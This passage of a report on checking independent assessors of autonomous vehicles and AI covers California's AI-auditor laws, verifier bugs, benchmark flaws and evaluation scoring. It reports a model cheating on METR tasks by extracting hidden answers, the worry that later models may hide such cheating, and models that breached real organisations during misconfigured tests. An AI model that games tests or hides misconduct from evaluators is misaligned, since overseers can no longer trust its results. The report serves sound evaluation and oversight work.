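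The second difficulty is that an assessor of an autonomous system produces no single reading that someone else can repeat. The back-checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same technology as the auditors they were checking. But an assessor who finds a safety case convincing has made a judgement, and if a second assessor disagrees, nobody knows which of them is wrong.

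Parts of the assessor's work can still be repeated. A second laboratory could measure the example vehicle's braking distance on a wet track, or test its detector on a new set of people under umbrellas. A regulator could check the assessor's judgements by planting an error. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the person paid to watch it notices. With the developer's help, a regulator might put braking figures from dry roads into the evidence for wet ones and see whether the assessor objects.

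A regulator could also compare how often different assessors pass a system, but this takes many cases. Emissions in Gujarat varied from day to day, so one mismatched reading proved nothing, and the researchers had more than 1,100 pairs of readings to average. If careful assessors pass 80% of vehicles, one of them would pass 14 in a row by chance only 4% of the time, so such a run would be suspicious. But an assessor who completes five assessments a year would need almost three years to complete 14. Even then, the comparison is fair only if the assessors received their cases at random, because an assessor with a high pass rate may have safer clients.

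Plant operators in Gujarat also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the trial. Where no authority can act on a bad report, better assessors may make reports more accurate without making vehicles safer. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries. The trial is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but much weaker evidence that this particular package would work for autonomous systems.

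### California's register and its voluntary tier

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on who may audit artificial intelligence. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 explicitly rules out such a requirement, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who introduced it, calls the framework voluntary. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading.

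Both laws deal with "covered" audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish would probably qualify, but a study of whether a model can deceive its overseers might not if no state law calls for one.

According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. Auditors must list the laws they audit under, any accreditations they hold and the standards they apply, and the agency publishes this information. AB 1405 requires audit teams to have the necessary skills, but auditors don't have to pass an examination before they register. The agency must also state publicly that registration is not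 an endorsement.

The rules on conflicts of interest are more specific:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed for the company.
- An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
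- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after finishing their work, but the final law has no waiting period.

Auditors must describe in their reports any gaps in the access or evidence they received. The report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors may not punish employees who report them. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

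SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above the register. The agency may designate some auditors as independent verification organisations if they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). These organisations may charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. Starting a year or more after designation, they must report annually to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their governance or funding. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance over conflicts of interest or false statements.

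CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an earlier version of the bill, in which the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward. Mondaq gives two different dates for the register:

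| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria for verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 May or 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered auditors must stop covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend whether verification organisations should work inside the leading AI companies, much as embedded evaluators now do. The recommendations also had to cover independent checks of the companies' safety frameworks, a government-verified "kill switch", and wider reporting of incidents in which a company loses control of a model.

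Illinois began by requiring annual audits, under a law its governor signed in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California instead regulates auditors without guaranteeing them work, and its register probably wouldn't cover an audit done only to satisfy Illinois.

### Objections and replies

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it objected that California would create its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, and to accept audits that companies commissioned for similar purposes if they meet the law's requirements. Companies would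 still have to show that an earlier audit meets all of those requirements.

The California Chamber of Commerce made nearly the opposite complaint, that there are too few standards. At a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, its representative called the bill premature and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to poor audits and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, told the same hearing that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could create similar public confidence in AI systems. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a financial auditor can check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, and nothing so precise exists yet for the safety of an AI agent. The final version of AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely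 recognised standards only where suitable ones are available.

The cost of a register can also keep out the people it needs. In 2025 the agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the scheme, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The bill has changed since then, but if 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, unlike most university laboratories.

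There is some risk of capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules meant to control them. OpenAI supported both bills, and SB 813 requires the working groups on the criteria to include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology, but they may prefer criteria that their employers already meet. The working groups must also include AI safety experts, and the agency makes the final decision. A company's support for a law is weak evidence of capture, since the company may just want one predictable set of rules.

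The Gujarat trial gives more reason to worry about a market for lenient auditors. California still lets the company choose its auditor and pay for the work. SB 813's ban on payment by result prevents an explicit bargain, but an auditor can still guess that a harsh report may lose it next year's contract. The law may even increase the demand for leniency, because a favourable audit could help a developer in court. But a lawyer for the injured person can attack a weak audit, and the auditor's documents should still exist because of the ten-year rule.

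The remaining objection is that people might hear that a registered auditor has approved a company and wrongly conclude that its AI is safe, when the auditor may have examined only procedures. The developers with the most to hide may also decline an audit. In Gujarat, about 30% of the plants in the trial filed no report in a given year, although the law required one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced AB 1405, defends outside auditors by saying that industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework". That is a good argument for having auditors, but it is equally strong against letting a company choose its own.

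### Who should appoint and pay?

The main proposals divide the two decisions differently:

| Who appoints the assessor | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer, whatever the result | It can quickly hire whoever has the right skills | The assessor may want to be hired again |
| The developer, with a compulsory change every few years | The developer | The assessor and the developer have less time to grow close | Each new assessor has to learn the system |
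| Users of the report, such as insurers | The users | They want to know the truth | Others can benefit without paying, and the developer controls access |
| The regulator, at random | Developers, through a central pool | The assessor gains no business by being lenient | It needs several competent assessors |
| The assessor and the developer, by agreement | Donors to the assessor | The assessor doesn't depend on the developer's money | The developer can refuse, and donations may stop |

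The first arrangement is the most common, and Aurora used it for the audit of its driverless trucks. A fee that doesn't depend on the result improves it slightly. In 2008 New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies agreed that the agencies would be paid for their ratings in advance. The client then can't threaten to withhold the fee, but it can still choose someone else next time.

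Evidence from Gujarat suggests that compulsory rotation is a weak safeguard, because the three-year limit there did not prevent widespread false reporting. A firm that has to give up one client still needs a reputation that will attract the next. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission recommended rotation for financial auditors after the Enron scandal, but Congress did not adopt it.

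Evidence from credit ratings gives some support to having users pay the assessor. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. For vehicles, insurers would be the natural customers because they pay for crashes. However, they care less about dangers that rarely lead to claims, and a developer could avoid insurers by insuring itself.

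A central pool with random assignment has the best evidence, though that evidence is for the Gujarat package as a whole. It also costs more. The flat fee was nearly twice the old average price, not counting the back-checks. The money came from funds raised for the study, so the trial did not test whether plants would accept a levy. This model also depends on the regulator, which could set the fee too low or let companies influence its list of approved assessors.

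For the example vehicle, a regulator could assign the braking and detection tests at random, since many laboratories can do them, and have another laboratory repeat a fifth of them. It would probably have to choose the reviewer of the safety case directly and publish its reasons. The same applies to AI agents while so few organisations can assess them. But a pool is useful with only one competent assessor, so regulators could stop the assessor's pay from depending on the developer's goodwill long before there are enough assessors to assign at random.

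## How are the assessor's tests and tools checked?

An independent, accredited assessor can still reach a wrong conclusion if its tools are faulty. In the 2023 competition for programs that verify neural networks, the program Marabou reported a proof for every problem in one benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results were later found to be unsound because of how Marabou used an outside solver. None of the competing programs had found a counterexample to the results.

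### Tool qualification in aviation

Aircraft developers often use a program to replace or shorten a required check. Unless someone verifies the program's output, the developers must show that the program gives at least as much confidence as the work it replaces. This process, called tool qualification, follows DO-330, a companion to the aircraft software standard DO-178C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-330 as one way, but not the only way, to meet the FAA's rules.

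The amount of evidence depends on the harm a faulty tool could do. A program that writes braking code could put an error into the vehicle, whereas a program that checks the code can only miss an error that is already there. A checking program needs more evidence if the developer also uses its result to skip other work, because an error it misses then has fewer later checks to pass. Cofer (2015), in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, gives the resulting levels, of which level 1 is the strictest:

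| What the tool does | Software level A (catastrophic) | B | C | D (minor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Checks something, and its result justifies skipping other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Checks something, and replaces only that check | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At levels 1 to 4, the tool must meet essentially the same objectives as the safety-critical software. At level 5, its users only have to write down what they need it to do and show with test cases that it does so. Cofer, who worked for the avionics company Rockwell Collins, notes that this is a lower standard than researchers in formal proof tend to expect. The aviation supplement on formal proof does require a sound method, meaning one that never reports a property as true when it may be false. A peer-reviewed paper is typical evidence of soundness. But programmers can implement a sound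 method incorrectly, and at level 5 little besides the users' test cases would reveal the error.

DO-330 also divides the work between the people who build a tool and those who use it. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that users must test the tool on the computers where they will run it, since it may behave differently there. If a previously qualified tool or the environment it runs in changes, the FAA asks for an analysis of the effects. This is awkward for research tools that change often. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of one such tool, warns that each release that changes what the tool can do may need a new qualification. A developer may therefore have to choose between a qualified old version and a better new one.

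### Proofs that a small program can check

It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can quickly check the answer 83 × 97. Proof certificates also rely on answers being easier to check than to find. A complicated program searches for a proof and writes it down as a certificate, and a much simpler program checks each step. A mistake in the search then can't cause a false result to be accepted, provided the checker works.

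Mebsout and Tinelli, in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, added certificates to a model checker called Kind 2. If they find no violation, most model checkers return only a verdict. Kind 2's certificate adds a condition from which the safety property follows. For the example vehicle, this condition might be that the distance to the obstacle is never less than the stopping distance. In the simplest case, the checker then confirms three statements:

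1. The condition holds at the start. The obstacle is 100 m away and the vehicle needs 43.3 m.
2. If the condition holds at one step, it also holds at the next.
3. Whenever the condition holds, the vehicle has not hit the obstacle.

Mebsout and Tinelli used CVC4, a general-purpose logic solver, to prove these statements. CVC4 is also complicated, so it writes out its own detailed proof for a smaller program to check.

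Errors can also arise when Kind 2 translates the engineers' model into logic. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof may describe the wrong system. The researchers therefore compared Kind 2's translation with that of JKind, which another team had written in a different programming language, and proved that the two translations behave alike in the respects that matter. They regard this as some evidence that the translation is right but not a guarantee, since both teams could have misread the same feature.

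In a NASA study from 2014 to 2016, engineers at Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated qualifying the model checker Kind 2 under DO-330. They prepared a qualification package for the whole model checker, then tried qualifying only the small proof checker. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues report in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* that the second approach is feasible. Because the study was a simulation, it did not test whether a regulator would agree.

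Certificates are also available for some proofs about neural networks. The toy network in the section on proof had an input x between 0 and 1, and the property was that its output y never exceeds 0.2. A violation would need y > 0.2, and the certificate rules this out in both cases:

- If the ReLU gives 0, then y = −x. Adding −x > 0.2 and x ≥ 0 gives 0 > 0.2, which is impossible.
- Otherwise y = x − 1. Adding x − 1 > 0.2 and 1 − x ≥ 0 also gives 0 > 0.2.

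The certificate lists the cases and the inequalities to add together, sometimes after multiplying them by a number. The checker only has to do the arithmetic and confirm that no case is missing.

Real certificates are much longer. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports certificates for 113 of 180 problems, which together contain more than 1.46 million cases. Marabou's built-in checker confirmed over 99.99% of the cases, and a separate trusted solver confirmed the rest. The earlier *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) reports 77 cases that the checker could not confirm, and suggests that very small numbers in the equations may have caused numerical trouble.

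Rounding can also affect the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic, although a checker should meet a higher standard than the program it checks. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) therefore describes a replacement written in Imandra, where researchers can also prove properties of the checker itself. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes directly verifying a mature neural-network verifier as nearly infeasible, so a small checker is the more practical option. But newer verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees do not yet produce certificates.

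### Planted errors in neural-network verifiers

Without a certificate, an assessor can test a verifier on problems whose answers are already known. Easy problems are of limited use because most verifiers first search quickly for counterexamples and may never start on a proof. Often nobody knows the right answer to harder problems, so competition organisers have compared the verifiers' answers with one another. This method fails if only one verifier can solve a problem or if several make the same mistake.

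Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to contain known errors. For each of ten chosen inputs, they picked a nearby point and trained the network to classify it wrongly but withstand other small changes to the input. They then attacked the networks with strong automatic searches and discarded every planted error the searches found, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. Each network also came with ten ordinary problems, so that a verifier's developers couldn't assume that every property was false.

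A verifier that reports a proof for a problem with a planted counterexample must be wrong. The researchers tested four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou:

| Verifier | False proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT | 4 to 10 of 20 problems on networks with average pooling, depending on the program and its settings | A mistake in a library that both use |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 19 of 20 on vision transformers, and 10 of 18 on networks with a function called tanh | Unknown, possibly its use of an outside solver |
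| Marabou, 2024 version | None, but it could not handle the vision transformers | |
| PyRAT | None, but it could not handle the vision transformers | |

Average pooling replaces each small block of numbers in an image with its average. The shared library assumed that neighbouring blocks never overlap or leave gaps, and returned wrong bounds without a warning when they did. An assessor who ran both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT as a precaution could therefore have received two matching false proofs. The library's developers have since fixed the mistake. None of the programs gave a false proof on the simplest types of network, so testing only on those would not have revealed any of the bugs.

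The developers of α,β-CROWN have since proposed versions of this benchmark for the annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) stated that every problem in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so participants knew that any reported proof probably came from a bug. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues say only that some of the problems have counterexamples. This is a better test because a program can't do well just by never reporting a proof.

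### Estimating how many faults remain

Planted faults can also help to estimate how many real ones an assessor has missed. Suppose someone plants 20 known faults in the example vehicle's software and documents without telling the assessor where they are. The assessor finds 16 of them, or 80%, and also finds 40 real faults. If the assessor found the same share of the real faults, their total number is

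40 ÷ (16/20) = 50

so about 10 are still undiscovered. The person who planted the faults must also remove the four that the assessor missed before anyone drives the vehicle.

The estimate is rough even if the method works perfectly. With only 20 planted faults, finding 16 is compatible at 95% confidence with a true detection rate from about 56% to 94%, so about 2 to 31 real faults could remain undiscovered. Planting more faults would narrow this range.

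The method also assumes that planted and real faults are equally hard to find, which is often wrong. A planted fault is usually a small change to something that exists, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. Real faults that survive until a late assessment have already escaped the developers' own checks, and some are omissions. If a document has no requirement for heavy rain, nobody can plant an error in that requirement. If the assessor finds 80% of the planted faults but only half of the real ones, the 40 real faults found are half of a total of 80. Another 40 remain, four times the estimate of 10.

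Planted faults can also make a program look worse than it is. Zhou and colleagues deliberately made their counterexamples very hard to find, so the share that a program finds would be a poor guide to how many ordinary ones it misses. Planting faults copied from past projects gives a better estimate, preferably faults that testing missed and that were found only in use.

### Comparing a simulator with the world

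To check a simulator, an assessor runs the same situation on a real track and in the simulator, then compares the results. The assessor should decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, and should use track measurements that the developers did not use to adjust the simulator. Otherwise, a close match may show only that the developers fitted the simulator to those measurements.

Even on fresh measurements, two errors may cancel out. Suppose a simulator gives the example vehicle too long a reaction time and brakes that are too strong:

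| | Real vehicle | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.5 s | 0.7 s |
| Braking on a dry road | 6 m/s² | 6.8 m/s² |
| Stopping distance from 20 m/s, dry | 43.3 m | 43.4 m |
| Stopping distance from 10 m/s, dry | 13.3 m | 14.4 m |
| Stopping distance from 20 m/s, wet (half the braking) | 76.7 m | 72.8 m |

If the assessor compares only dry stops from 20 m/s, the simulator looks accurate to within 10 cm, but on a wet road it underestimates the stopping distance by almost 4 m. A vehicle with a sensing range of 75 m would pass in the simulator and fail on the road. The assessor can expose the error by testing at several speeds, or by comparing the vehicle's speed throughout the stop instead of only the final distance.

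Cameras need a separate comparison because the pedestrian detector may respond differently to a simulated street than to a real one, even if the simulation looks convincing to people. For instance, the simulated coats may have unusually sharp edges. The assessor can photograph a real scene, recreate it in the simulator, and check whether the detector finds the same people at the same distances in both. Comparing overall miss rates is not enough, since a simulator could match the real rate by making detection too easy at dusk and too hard in daylight.

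A good match between simulated and real results supports the simulator only for conditions similar to those compared. Simulators are most useful for situations too dangerous to stage, such as a child running into fast traffic, but few real measurements exist for these situations. The assessor can check parts of the simulation separately, for example by using a dummy on a rail to check the child's movement and an empty wet track to check the brakes. But these checks don't show whether the parts interact in the simulator as they do on the road.

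### Flawed benchmarks for AI models

Assessors of AI models use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, usually automatic. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair software. The model receives a description of a problem from a real open-source project and writes a code change, which must pass tests the model has not seen. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 such problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500.

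That review missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One test required a function with a particular name, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

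Faults of this kind make models look less capable than they are, but OpenAI also found an error that makes them look more capable. All the models it examined, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from some of the problems, so they had probably seen those problems in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

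OpenAI later also audited the coding benchmark it had recommended. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks in more depth and a researcher made the final judgement, which resulted in a count of 200 broken tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task separately and counted 249. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

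Reported scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete repairs. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The true share of broken tasks could be higher than either count, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. Similarly, the audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that a model had trouble with, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass.

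Mathematical benchmarks have had similar flaws. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) presents a corrected version from June 2026, which addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 to 43 problems.

An outside assessor can check its own software by reproducing a score that someone else has published. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, did this before using SWE-bench Pro. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that CAIS reproduced OpenAI's result for GPT-5.4 and repaired several faults in the software that runs the tests. This is a useful check on the assessor's setup, but if both organisations use the same broken tasks, they can get the same wrong score.

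### One test with three results

The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. METR measures how long a task an AI model can complete half the time, with length defined by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated on these tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested in the same way. The result depends on how METR scores these attempts:

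| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the assessor leaves out the attempts that involved cheating.

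Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a weakness. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a fault in the test. Excluding such attempts removed all of METR's data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded from the long-term trend, and from other scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. That conclusion is plausible but less independent than a robust measurement by METR would have been. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review the report and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

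The two lower figures depend on METR noticing the cheating. If a later model shows less of it, the model may be more honest or better at hiding the cheating. METR says a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could make it more concerned, and that an outside test just before release cannot establish which explanation is correct.

### Tests that reached real organisations

A misconfigured test can also do harm. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, and Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that models in misconfigured tests had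 reached real organisations.

The test setup should have confined the models to practice targets, but it did not. For the example vehicle, the equivalent would be testing emergency manoeuvres on a closed track with its gate to the public road open. Such a test can accurately measure what the vehicle can do and still be unacceptable.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A pause prevents further harm while engineers look for the fault, but it doesn't show that the new boundary works. Someone who didn't build the boundary should test it before the work resumes.

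### What a second assessor should check

A second assessor rarely has time to repeat the whole assessment, but can examine the instruments behind its most important results. The cases above suggest checking:

- whether the first assessor tried each tool on problems with known answers, including hidden errors, and on the kinds of network or software that the real system contains;
- whether a separate, simpler program can confirm the proofs, and whether the translation of the system into the tool's language is right;
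- which libraries, solvers and data two agreeing tools have in common;
- whether the version of the tool and the computers it ran on are the ones that someone tested;
- which real measurements support the simulator, whether its developers had already used them to adjust it, and how far the simulated conditions go beyond them;
- a random sample of passes as well as failures, since tests can accept wrong answers and reject right ones;
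- whether the developer could have trained the system on the test cases;
- whether the assessor fixed the scoring rules before seeing the results, and how much the result changes under other reasonable rules;
- how the assessor looked for cheating, and how many planted examples of it the search found;
- whether someone tested the boundary between the test and the outside world before the first run, who watched it during the test, and who could stop the run.
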